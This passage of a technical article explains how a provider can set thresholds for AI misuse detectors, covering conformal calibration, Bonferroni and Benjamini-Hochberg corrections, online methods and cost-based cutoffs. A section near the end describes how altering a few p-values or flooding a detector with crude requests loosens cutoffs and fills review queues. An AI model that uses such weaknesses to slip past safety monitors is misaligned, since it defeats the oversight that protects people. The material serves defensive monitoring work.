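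Identifying the right detector also requires a reference set that includes harmful interactions. If the biology detector reacts to anything that sounds dangerous, it may fire on many cyberattack requests. The provider could not discover this from harmless interactions alone, so it would have to measure the biology detector's false alarms on other kinds of harm too.

### Ten tests or a hundred million

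What a Bonferroni correction requires depends on the family of tests it covers. If ten detectors screen each interaction and the chance of any false flag on a harmless one is limited to 0.1%, each detector is allowed a rate of 0.01%. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the reference set needs at least 9,999 harmless interactions. A provider with 10 million interactions a day receives that many in under two minutes. With only 9,999, each detector's threshold is its highest reference score. About 200,000 would keep each detector's actual rate between roughly 0.006% and 0.015% in 95% of cases. Both sizes are practical, and the 0.1% limit allows at most about 10,000 false flags a day.

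Now suppose the provider wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole day. The family then contains 100 million tests, and each test can have a false-alarm rate of at most 5 in 10 billion. The reference set would need about 2 billion harmless interactions, which is 200 days of all the provider's traffic. Unlabelled traffic would be unsuitable because it would include about 20,000 harmful interactions.

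Even with a perfect reference set, the detectors would miss almost all harmful interactions. The bell-curve detector used earlier, whose scores average 0 on harmless interactions and 2 on harmful ones, would need a threshold of 6.1 and would catch about one harmful interaction in 50,000. With 100 harmful interactions a day, it would catch about one every 500 days.

A more sophisticated correction would hardly improve on Bonferroni. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for prediction sets, and the argument carries over to alarms. If harmless interactions are independent draws, their false alarms are related only through the shared threshold. As the reference set grows, the threshold approaches a fixed value and the false alarms become close to independent. The chance of no false alarm in m harmless interactions then approaches (1 − f)^m, where f is the false-positive rate. Keeping that chance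 at 95% requires f to be about 0.05/m, nearly the same as Bonferroni's limit.

With a reference set of limited size, the ranking argument leads to nearly the same data requirement as a Bonferroni correction. Suppose the provider merges its ten detectors into one score and sets the threshold at the highest of n reference scores. Among the n reference interactions and m new harmless ones, the highest score is equally likely to belong to any of them, so the chance of at least one false alarm is m/(n + m). Keeping that chance to 5% over 10 million new interactions requires 190 million reference interactions. A Bonferroni correction on the same merged score would require 200 million.

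Some useful families of tests fall between a single interaction and a whole day. Schirmer and colleagues used all the checks on a single reply. Another option is all the tests in a session, which number 200 if ten detectors each screen twenty requests. To keep the chance of interrupting a harmless session to at most 1%, each test can then have a false-alarm rate of only 0.005%, which requires at least 19,999 reference interactions.

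A provider that sets thresholds for a smaller family of tests than the one that matters will get more false alarms than it planned. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of choice on robots, comparing thresholds set separately for each moment of a run with thresholds set for the whole run. For one robot policy, the alarm came on average 15% of the way through failed runs with the separate thresholds and 45% with the whole-run thresholds, counting a missed failure as 100%. But balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 62% with the separate thresholds and 74% with the whole-run thresholds.

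The family should also leave out tests that cannot cause the error in question. At Spotify, a new feature ships only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric, such as one for app crashes, shows no unacceptable damage. A mistaken pass on a guardrail cannot by itself cause a useless feature to ship. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, Schultzberg therefore divides a 5% budget by two, giving each success metric 2.5%. Dividing by all twelve metrics would give each 0.4%. Similarly, if two of a provider's ten detectors can block a reply and the other eight only write to a log, each blocking detector can have half the budget for wrongful blocks. A detector that only confirms another's alarm before a block needs no share.

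Schultzberg argues that family-wise control suits decisions in which every false positive does its own damage. Blocking one person's request is such a decision, but a few false alarms among many genuine flags in reviewers' daily queue usually do little harm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that stricter limits on each test also cause genuine anomalies to be missed, and that such limits are a poor guide to the quality of what gets flagged. For a queue, it is usually better to limit the share of flags that are false alarms.

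### What the stricter thresholds miss

Dividing the budget lowers recall even when the family is sensibly chosen, as the example with two bell-curve detectors showed. The table extends that example to larger sets of detectors, again with a total budget of 1%.

| Detectors sharing the 1% | Rate for each | Threshold | Recall on harm that the detector responds to | Smallest usable reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
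| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 99 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 28% | 199 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.88 | 19% | 499 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 999 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 4% | 9,999 |

A detector that catches nothing the others miss lowers their recall, because it uses part of the shared false-alarm budget. Removing five such detectors from a set of ten would raise the recall of each remaining one from 14% to 19%.

The correction reduces recall less when the detectors are better. If harmful scores averaged 4 instead of 2, splitting the false-alarm budget among ten detectors would lower recall from 95% to 82%. If they averaged 6, recall would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

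### Unequal shares

The union bound only requires the shares to add up to α, so the provider can give some detectors more than others. Suppose ten bell-curve detectors share 1%, and the provider gives half of it to the one for biological weapons. That detector's recall rises from 14% to 28%. The other nine get 0.056% each, and their recall falls to 10%. If all ten harms are equally common, the ten detectors together catch about a tenth fewer harmful requests. The change therefore makes sense only if missing a biological-weapons request is more than about twice as bad as any other miss.

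Shares can also depend on how easily each detector recognizes its harm. The largest share should go to the detector whose recall rises most when its threshold is loosened, which isn't always the best detector. Suppose two detectors share a total false-alarm rate of 1%, and harmful scores average 6 on the first and 2 on the second. The first catches 99% of its harm at a rate of only 0.01%. Giving the second the remaining 0.99% raises its recall to 37%, from 28% under an equal split, while the first loses about one point. A detector whose harmful scores average only 0.5 should also get little, since it catches just 2% of its harm even at a rate of 0.5%.

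The provider must set the shares before it sees an interaction's scores. If it always gave the whole budget to the detector with the smallest p-value, every detector would in effect have the full 1%, and the combined rate for ten could reach 10%. A detector with a small share needs a larger reference set.

### Calibrating the smallest p-value directly

A Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which no two detectors flag the same harmless interaction. In practice, false alarms overlap, so the combined false-alarm rate falls below the limit. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a large overlap among layered safeguards on harmless prompts: 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with the 81% expected if their errors were independent. The strictest safeguard alone refused 39%.

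A provider can recover the unused budget by calibrating the smallest of the detectors' p-values, as described earlier. Suppose ten detectors score the same 2,000 harmless interactions, and the budget is 1%. The provider finds the smallest p-value for each interaction and sets the cutoff so that about 20 of the 2,000 fall at or below it. If all ten detectors give their most extreme scores to the same 20 interactions, each detector can flag all 20, which is the full 1%. If no two detectors give their most extreme scores to the same interaction, each can flag only two, or 0.1%, as under Bonferroni. To give the detectors unequal shares, the provider divides each p-value by its detector's share before taking the smallest.

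The idea goes back to resampling methods that Westfall and Young published in 1993. Timans, Straehle and colleagues adapted it to conformal prediction in *Max-Rank* (2023) and proved that it does at least as well as Bonferroni when the tests are independent or positively dependent. It does not improve on Bonferroni when errors tend not to occur together. Their experiments concern prediction intervals, where an unused error budget makes the intervals wider than necessary. In one experiment, they predicted 16 quantities at once from a set of product prices, with intervals meant to cover all 16 at least 90% of the time. Bonferroni's intervals did so 96% of the time, while max-rank's did so 90% of the time and were 29% narrower.

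Max-rank also avoided the problem of scores on different scales, because it uses ranks. On website-traffic data with three quantities, it gave the narrowest intervals, with an average width of 32.3, compared with 46.7 for Bonferroni and 53.8 for calibrating the largest raw error.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares Bonferroni thresholds with a threshold calibrated directly on the highest score across all steps. The team monitored an image generator at each of its 18 steps for signs that it was copying a training image, with a 5% false-alarm budget for the whole process. For the two monitors tested, false-alarm rates were 2.1% and 1.7% with Bonferroni, and 4.4% and 5.0% with direct calibration. Recall was above 99% with both methods, so Bonferroni's stricter thresholds lost almost no detections, although one monitor raised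 its alarms noticeably earlier with direct calibration. The task was easier than most real monitoring because the team excluded 17,015 of its 25,000 images as neither clear copies nor clearly original.

Bonferroni needed at least 359 reference cases in that experiment, and direct calibration needed 19. For K tests and an error budget of α, the minimums are K/α − 1 and 1/α − 1. Wang had only three healthy training runs. Ten tests with a 5% budget would have required at least 199 under Bonferroni and 19 with direct calibration. The smaller number is enough only if the detectors' scores already share a scale, as they did for Jing and colleagues. Otherwise the provider also needs enough data to convert each detector's extreme scores into distinct p-values.

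Timans and colleagues used a single reference set for both the conversion and the final calibration. They found that, with independent tests and a 5% budget, the set should contain roughly 100 times as many cases as there are tests. With a smaller set, the thresholds fit too closely to the cases used to check them. This is a milder form of the error behind Wang's 98.5% false-alarm rate.

For safety detectors, calibrating the total false-alarm rate directly may add little recall over Bonferroni. When Karne set pairs of detectors to 1% each, a typical pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. If the same proportion of false alarms overlapped at stricter thresholds, direct calibration to a total of 1% would let each detector flag about 0.56% of harmless prompts, instead of Bonferroni's 0.5%. In the bell-curve example, that adds just over one percentage point of recall. The gain is larger when detectors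 overlap more. If ten detectors' false alarms overlapped enough to halve their total, each could flag 0.2% of harmless prompts instead of 0.1%, and recall would rise from 14% to 19%.

Direct calibration requires every detector to score the same harmless interactions, so a provider that normally runs an expensive classifier only on suspicious traffic must run it specially on the reference set. With Bonferroni, each team can calibrate its own detector on its own data. But thresholds calibrated separately may not keep false alarms within the intended limit once the detectors run together. Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled safeguards refused 83% of the harmless prompts, compared with the 60% calculated from each safeguard's separate refusals, because the safeguards affected one another. A provider whose safeguards interact like this should calibrate the assembled system.

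A provider that adds a detector must run it on the stored reference interactions and reset the common cutoff. Under Bonferroni, adding an eleventh detector lowers each one's share of a 1% budget from 0.1% to 0.091%, which also changes every threshold. A provider that expects to add detectors can avoid changing the existing thresholds by reserving part of the budget, say 0.2%, and giving each new detector a share of it.

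## When is it better to control the share of false alarms among flags?

A reviewer who opens 100 flagged interactions and finds 50 harmful ones has probably had a useful day, although half the queue was false alarms. The false discovery rate (FDR) measures that share. If a provider flags R interactions and V of them are harmless, the false discovery proportion is V/R, or zero if R is zero. The FDR is its average:

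FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

Bates and colleagues give the example of fraud detection, where someone may have to investigate each suspicious transaction and perhaps contact the customer. Limiting the FDR keeps the effort spent on innocent customers in proportion to the number of frauds found.

An FDR limit is much less suitable for blocking, because each wrongful block does harm regardless of how many other blocks are correct. The usual method of limiting the FDR also sets its cutoff from the whole day's traffic, so the same harmless request could pass on Monday and be blocked on Tuesday because other people's requests had changed.

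### The procedure on ten p-values

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual method in 1995, and *Multiple testing* (2026) describes it as by far the most popular one. To apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) to m interactions with a target q, the provider takes these steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the second with 2q/m, and so on, up to q for the largest.
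3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that interaction and every interaction with a smaller p-value. If no p-value is within its limit, flag nothing.

Here is an example with ten p-values and a 10% target.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Estimated share of false alarms if the cutoff is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | 11.3% |
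| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.05 | 12.4% |
| 6 | 0.071 | 0.06 | 11.8% |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 30% |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 48% |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so BH flags the first four interactions, including the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. A Bonferroni correction with a 10% budget would compare every p-value with 0.01 and flag only two.

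The last column gives another way to understand the procedure. A harmless interaction has a p-value at or below t with probability at most t, so a cutoff of t produces at most m·t false alarms on average. Dividing m·t by the number of interactions flagged at that cutoff gives an estimate of the share that are false alarms. BH uses the largest cutoff at which this estimate is at most q. In the example, that cutoff is 0.04, and the estimate is 10 × 0.04 / 4 = 10%.

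The estimate alone does not prove that BH keeps the FDR below q, because the cutoff depends on the same p-values. The proof looks at one harmless interaction and holds all the other p-values fixed. Let r be the number of interactions that BH would flag if this one had a p-value of zero. BH flags this interaction exactly when its p-value is at most rq/m, and it then flags r interactions in total. If the p-values are independent, this happens with probability at most rq/m, and the interaction then adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion. Its average contribution is therefore at most q/m. Adding up the contributions of all m₀ harmless interactions gives

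FDR ≤ q·m₀/m

When many interactions are harmful, the harmless share (m₀/m) is well below 1 and BH is stricter than it needs to be. In *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, Goeman (2026) uses this slack to build a method that never flags fewer cases than BH. On one set of 4,289 tests with a 5% target, it raised detections from 767 to 801. A provider whose traffic is 99.999% harmless has almost no slack to use.

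### One hundred harmful interactions among ten million

With 10 million interactions and a target of 50%, BH can flag 100 interactions only if their p-values are at or below 0.5 × 100 / 10,000,000, which is 5 in a million. That cutoff is 200 times stricter than the 0.1% cutoff in the first example, which produced about 10,000 false alarms a day. The stricter cutoff should produce about 50 a day.

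The number of harmful interactions BH finds depends on the detector. The table uses the earlier bell-curve detectors, whose harmless scores average 0. We assume there are 100 harmful interactions and a reference set large enough to make the p-values practically exact.

| Average score of harmful interactions | Harmful flagged by BH, q = 50% | Harmless flagged by BH | Harmful flagged at a fixed 0.1% rate | Harmless flagged at that rate |
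|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fewer than 1 | about 2 | 14 | 10,000 |
| 4 | about 30 | about 30 | 82 | 10,000 |
| 5 | about 75 | about 75 | 97 | 10,000 |
| 6 | about 96 | about 96 | nearly 100 | 10,000 |

With the second detector, BH shortens the queue from about 10,000 interactions to 60 but misses another 52 harmful ones. An FDR limit does not cap misses, so if the detector is weak, the queue will contain almost no harmful interactions.

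The strict cutoff also requires a large reference set, because conformal p-values can be as low as 5 in a million only with at least 199,999 harmless reference interactions. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) gives a general rule. If BH would detect k true cases with exact p-values, it needs about m/(qk) reference examples to perform nearly as well with conformal ones. This is again 200,000 examples when k = 100, but it rises to 20 million, or two days of the provider's traffic, when only one case is detectable. Reference sets of a similar size exist in astronomy. Mary and Roquain applied the method to a search for faint galaxies with about 3.3 million tests and as many reference cases.

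A random sample of 200,000 interactions would contain about two harmful ones, but the provider doesn't have to label the whole sample to remove them. Only the highest scores affect the cutoff, so a reviewer can read the interactions in order of score, highest first, and stop once he or she has found enough harmless ones.

### Quiet days and sudden floods

On a day with no harmful interactions, every flag is a false alarm. The false discovery proportion is then 1 if BH flags anything and 0 if it doesn't, so the FDR equals the chance of at least one flag. A 50% target therefore allows a queue of only false alarms on half of all attack-free days. These queues are usually short, with an average of about four interactions if the p-values are independent and exact.

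The shortest nonempty queues are much longer if the reference set is small. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, shows that with k harmless reference cases, BH must flag either nothing or at least m/(q(k + 1)) cases. For the provider with 199,999 reference interactions, the minimum is 100. If only ten harmful interactions arrive one day, at least 90% of the flags in any nonempty queue will be false alarms. To keep the average share of false alarms at 50%, BH must leave the queue empty often enough that the chance of any flags that day is at most 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. Even a detector that separates harmful from harmless interactions perfectly would catch at most about 56% of the harmful ones on average. A reference set ten times larger would reduce the minimum to ten flags.

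A flood of obvious attacks has the opposite effect. Suppose someone sends 10,000 copies of a crude request that the detector always recognizes, on top of the usual 100 harmful interactions. BH can now flag about 20,000 interactions, so its cutoff loosens to 0.1%. About half the queue is harmless, as the target allows. But after reviewers dismiss the copies in bulk, the queue still contains about 10,000 harmless interactions and, with the second detector in the table, 82 harmful ones, so less than 1% of what remains is harmful.

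As Lyu and Wang (2026) point out in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, true detections lower the share of false alarms directly but also loosen the cutoff, which lets in more false alarms. A provider can reduce the problem by counting each group of near-identical interactions once before running BH. It can also run BH separately for each kind of harm, so that a wave of spam doesn't loosen the cutoff for biological weapons. The rarest harms then get very strict cutoffs, because only their own few detections can loosen them.

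### What shared reference data and overlapping detectors do

The proof above assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same reference set. If its scores are unusually low, every new interaction will look more suspicious than it should. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two harmless interactions have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of interactions in the reference set. This correlation is tiny, but its effect can add up over many tests. Fisher's combination test adds the logarithms of all p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. When a large batch is three times the size of the reference set, the test gives false alarms 20.5% of the time instead of 5%.

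BH remains valid under this kind of dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, this means that when one harmless interaction has a larger p-value, the other p-values tend to be larger too, or at least no smaller. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH keeps the FDR at or below q·m₀/m under PRDS. The result for conformal p-values requires harmless interactions to be independent of one another and of the reference data, so a thousand near-copies from one customer's template could invalidate it.

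The guarantee also holds only on average over reference sets. At the cutoff of 5 in a million, a provider with about 200,000 reference interactions should expect 50 false alarms a day, but one reference set in ten would produce more than 115. Bates and colleagues' adjusted p-values, described earlier, are independent once the reference set is fixed and remain valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. At 90%, the smallest adjusted p-value possible with n reference interactions is about 4.6/n, so the provider would need about 920,000 of them to reach the same cutoff and flag 100 interactions.

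Running several detectors on the same interactions creates a different problem. If ten detectors each give a p-value to 10 million interactions, BH has to sort 100 million p-values. PRDS is not guaranteed for these p-values, because two detectors might react to the same text in opposite ways. For example, one might give high scores to computer code and the other to casual conversation.

For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH kept the FDR at or below its target for two-sided tests on normally distributed scores, however the scores were correlated. A two-sided test flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, as some anomaly detectors do. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this belief with an example whose FDR is above 1.04% at a 1% target. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof.

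Lei (2026) found larger excesses in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* For one-sided tests, where only high scores are suspicious, some correlations push the FDR to about 1.83% at a 1% target and 15.2% at a 10% target. The same formula gives 60% at a 50% target. In these examples, harmless scores rise when harmful scores fall, so false alarms increase as true detections drop. If scores are normally distributed and every harmless score has a zero or positive correlation with every other score, the FDR cannot exceed its target. Lyu and Wang also prove that, for a fixed number of such tests, the excess can persist at very low targets only if some harmless score is almost perfectly correlated with another score, positively or negatively. Ordinary detectors are unlikely to produce the worst case, but a provider cannot rule it out from the separate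 p-values alone.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction keeps the FDR at or below q under any dependence. It runs BH with a smaller target, q/H, where

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

This sum, H, is close to the natural logarithm of m plus 0.58. *Anchored multiple testing* (2026) gives a short argument for why dividing q by H works. It divides the range of possible cutoffs into m bands of equal width a = q/(mH). If BH flags a harmless interaction whose p-value lies in band k, it must have flagged at least k interactions, so this one adds at most 1/k to the false discovery proportion. If a harmless p-value is uniform, it has probability a of falling in each band, so its average contribution is at most a(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) = aH = q/m, the same as in the earlier proof. This argument holds however the p-values are related.

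For 10 million p-values, H is 16.7, so a 50% target becomes 3.0%. The detector whose harmful scores average 4 then finds about 7 harmful interactions instead of 30. Flagging 100 interactions would require 3.3 million reference examples instead of 200,000. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that never flags fewer cases than the original and is still valid under any dependence.

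A provider can usually avoid this drawback by calibrating one combined score per interaction, as described earlier. BH then runs on 10 million p-values instead of 100 million, and the proof by Bates and colleagues applies to them regardless of how the detectors' errors overlap.

Combining scores first also makes the FDR apply to the interactions that reviewers open. Suppose the provider instead runs BH on every pair of detector and interaction, and eight detectors each flag the same ten harmful interactions. That gives 80 true detections, so a 50% FDR target can allow 80 false ones. If those fall on 80 different harmless interactions, reviewers open 90 interactions, and 89% of them are false alarms.

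### Interactions that arrive one at a time

BH needs all the p-values before it can set a cutoff. That works for a queue that reviewers open the next morning, but if the provider must act immediately, an interaction at 9 a.m. cannot wait for the evening's traffic. Running BH every hour shortens the wait, but the FDR limit then applies to each hour separately. With a 50% target, up to half of the hours without attacks can produce a queue of only false alarms.

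Online procedures decide on each interaction as it arrives, using only earlier results. They treat the permitted error as a budget. Each interaction's cutoff uses up part of the budget, and each flag adds some back. Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the idea in 2008 as alpha-investing. In their method, an interaction with cutoff a reduces the budget by a/(1 − a) if the provider doesn't flag it, and each flag adds a fixed amount of at most q. Alpha-investing limits a measure closely related to the FDR, based on the ratio of expected false alarms to expected flags.

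LORD, a later method, sets the cutoffs by a fixed schedule that restarts with every flag. In its improved form, the sum of all cutoffs so far never exceeds q times the number of flags, or q before the first flag. BH makes the same comparison, with m·t in place of the sum. If the provider flags one interaction in 100,000 and the target is 50%, the cutoffs can average 0.5/100,000, or 5 in a million, as in the batch example.

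SAFFRON is designed to save budget on interactions that look harmful. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, a p-value below the cutoff uses no budget, and one above it uses twice the usual amount. Half of harmless p-values are above 0.5, so harmless traffic still uses the usual amount on average. The saving comes from harmful interactions, which mostly have small p-values. If only one interaction in 100,000 is harmful, SAFFRON saves almost nothing.

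In all these methods, the cutoffs shrink during long quiet periods, so the first attack after a quiet week must meet a very strict cutoff to be flagged. With conformal p-values, the procedure can permanently stop flagging. If the reference set contains 199,999 interactions, a cutoff below 5 in a million can never flag anything. A starting budget of 0.5 covers at most 100,000 interactions at or above that cutoff, which is about 14 minutes of traffic. If LORD flags nothing in that time, it can never gain more budget. Even with a perfect detector, the chance of this happening at the start is at least about 20%. To prevent it, the provider would need a much larger reference set or a rule for restarting the budget, but the guarantee would then cover only the period since the last restart.

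The standard proofs for online methods also require each harmless p-value to remain valid given the earlier decisions. Ordinary conformal p-values don't quite meet this condition, because earlier decisions carry information about the shared reference set. The adjusted p-values from Bates and colleagues meet it for most reference sets. A simpler option is to run BH on yesterday's traffic and use the resulting cutoff today. This gives a known false-positive rate but no FDR guarantee, since there may be fewer attacks today.

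### Bounds for the queue at hand

An FDR limit of 50% applies to the average share of false alarms, so the share in a single day's queue can still be anywhere from zero to 100%. FDR control also requires the provider to choose the target, q, before looking at the results. An analyst who starts at 5%, finds the queue too short and raises the target until the queue is long enough cannot treat the final target as a valid limit.

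Song, Jin and Candès (2026) solve both problems in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. Their method gives an upper bound on the actual share of false alarms at every possible cutoff. All of these bounds hold at once with a probability the analyst chooses, such as 90%. The analyst can therefore look at the whole list, pick any cutoff and still rely on its bound.

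The method works because the joint distribution of harmless conformal p-values depends only on the sizes of the reference set and the new batch, provided that the scores are exchangeable and have no ties. A program can therefore simulate this distribution without any information about the detector. It counts how many p-values in each simulated batch fall at or below each cutoff, then finds a curve that stays above the counts at all cutoffs in 90% of simulations. Dividing the curve's height at a cutoff by the number of interactions actually flagged at that cutoff gives the bound on the share of false alarms.

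Song and colleagues tighten the bound on false alarms in two ways. First, they use the bound at a strict cutoff to limit the bound at a looser one, since a looser cutoff that adds five flags can add at most five false alarms. Second, they use the number of large p-values to limit how many interactions can be harmless. This second improvement would help little when nearly all traffic is harmless, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of interactions.

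In a simulation with 1,000 reference cases and 1,000 new cases, 10% of them outliers, the bounds held at every cutoff in 96 of 100 runs. On real data about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, they held in 92 of 100 runs, and the target was 90% in both experiments. Song and colleagues also simulated an analyst who raises q in steps of five percentage points until the selection contains at least 5% of the cases. The final q was lower than the true share of false alarms, while the bound stayed above the true share. The drawback is that the bound can be well above the true share at any single cutoff.

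A provider could not copy the settings from these experiments. The version that Song and colleagues used most keeps the curve flat below a cutoff of 1%, so on 10 million interactions its bound would be at least 100,000 false alarms at every stricter cutoff, which is useless for a queue of 100. The provider would have to choose a curve that stays tight at cutoffs of a few in a million, and the experiments don't show how well the method works there.

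### Altered p-values

Since BH sets one cutoff for the whole batch, changing a few p-values can change whether many other interactions are flagged. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) studies how far the FDR can rise if someone alters a few p-values before BH runs. In simulations with 900 harmless and 100 harmful cases and a 10% target, the increase depended mainly on how well the scores separated the two groups. When harmful scores averaged two standard deviations above harmless ones, altering one p-value raised the FDR from 9% to 14%, and altering ten raised it to 36%. When the difference was one standard deviation, altering one p-value raised the FDR to 75%.

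BH is most fragile when it would otherwise flag very little, because a few extra flags then make up most of the queue. Those extra flags have little effect when a strong detector makes many true detections. In a test on 1,000 real credit-card transactions, 100 of them fraudulent, Chen and colleagues raised the average share of false alarms among flags from 9% to 31% by altering 20 p-values. A provider that screens for rare harm has few true detections to offset such changes, so it should use the FDR target to plan reviewers' workload, not as a security guarantee.

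The same thing can happen without an attacker. Choi gives an example with 2,000 cases, 80% of them harmless, and 999 harmless reference cases. If 1.5% of the harmless cases score above the whole reference set and the detector gives every harmful case a low score, the FDR is at least 82% at a 10% target. In the 10-million-interaction example, 100 unusual but harmless requests, perhaps from a new product feature, would be enough if they all scored above the 199,999 reference interactions. BH would put every one in the queue, even on a day without attacks. The overall false-positive rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points.

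## What threshold do the costs of errors imply?

Conformal calibration, the Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure all start from an error limit the provider has already chosen, such as a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A provider that can say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm can calculate the threshold from that comparison instead.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the principle, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless interaction, c_FN the cost of passing a harmful one, and p the probability that an interaction is harmful, given its score. Correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the interaction then costs p × c_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

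p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The probability p combines the detector's evidence with the prevalence π. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an interaction is harmful equal its likelihood ratio L times the prior odds, π/(1 − π). Putting this into the rule gives

L > (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − π)/π

This is a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, which is the optimal form of rule under the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The error costs and the prevalence determine the value of the cutoff.

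### When a miss costs 10,000 false alarms

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one interaction in 100,000 is harmful. The provider should then flag any interaction with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, even though an interaction at that cutoff is 99.99% likely to be harmless. This requires a likelihood ratio above 99,999/10,000, or almost exactly 10.

The cutoff depends on the product of the cost ratio and the prevalence, so a tenfold error in either one moves it tenfold. If the provider overestimates the cost of a miss tenfold, it will flag at a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 10. If it underestimates the prevalence tenfold, it will wait for a ratio of 100. If it underestimates both the prevalence and the cost of a miss tenfold, it will wait for a ratio of 1,000.

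The table applies these cutoffs to two of the earlier bell-curve detectors, whose scores for harmful interactions average 2 and 4. Each detector screens 10 million interactions, of which 100 are harmful. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10,000.

| Average harmful score | Likelihood ratio required | Harmless flagged per day | Harmful flagged, out of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
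| 2 | 1 | 1,587,000 | 84 | 1,745,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 157,000 | 44 | 717,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 4,800 | 10 | 908,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 228,000 | 98 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 50,000 | 92 | 127,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 8,100 | 80 | 206,000 |

Flagging nothing would result in a total error cost of 1,000,000, so a provider that uses the weaker detector and sets the cutoff ten times too low does worse than it would with no detector. The same mistakes in setting the cutoff add much less to the total with the stronger detector, because few interactions have scores in the doubtful range.

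Each kind of harm has its own cutoff. If help with biological weapons is a hundred times rarer than in the example but a hundred times as costly to miss, the required ratio is still 10. When several detectors read the same interaction, the expected cost of passing it is the sum of each harm's probability times its cost. Suppose a cyberattack detector and a biology detector each put the probability of their harm at 0.006%, and missing either harm costs as much as 10,000 false alarms. Neither probability reaches the 0.01% cutoff, but the expected cost of passing the interaction is 1.2 times that of a false alarm, so the provider should flag it. This assumes that each probability takes the other detector's score into account.

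### What the rule needs

The cost rule needs accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that fixed cost thresholds do not guarantee any error rate when a classifier is overconfident or otherwise poorly calibrated. Checking calibration near a threshold of 0.01% requires many labels, because only one in 10,000 interactions with scores near the threshold should be harmful. A provider would have to label about 100,000 of these interactions to find ten harmful ones.

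The probabilities must also match the prevalence in real traffic. If a detector was calibrated on half-harmful data, the required likelihood ratio of 10 corresponds to a cutoff of 10/11, or about 0.91, on the uncorrected score. A provider that applied the 0.01% threshold to uncorrected scores would flag almost everything. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which deals with medical classifiers, combines both corrections in one rule that adjusts the score for prevalence and then compares it with the cost threshold.

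A provider doesn't need calibrated probabilities if it tries every threshold on labelled examples and chooses the one with the lowest cost of errors. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) credits a version of this method to Sheng and Ling (2006). The provider must still weight the harmful and harmless examples by their real prevalence. Because the threshold is set after training, the provider can change it when the costs change without retraining the detector.

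The costs are the hardest input to agree on when the harm is extreme. Suppose two experts agree that a false alarm costs a user 10 cents' worth of time and that a biological attack would cost $1 trillion. One thinks a missed request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to such an attack, and the other thinks one in a billion. Testing the detector can't settle this disagreement. The average cost of a miss is $1 million for the first expert and $1,000 for the second, so the required likelihood ratios are 0.01 and 10. With the weaker detector in the table, the first expert would flag 90% of harmless interactions and the second 1.6%.

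When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, it compared the false alarms with delaying the model's general release by weeks or months. It did not quantify the harm from misuse. The comparison makes a false alarm seem less harmful, since a biologist who gets an answer from a weaker model has lost little compared with having no new model at all.

Anthropic describes the result as a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. The company made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Under the cost rule, a wider margin means flagging at a lower probability of harm. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A later cybersecurity classifier blocked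 one reported misuse technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

### A cap in place of a price

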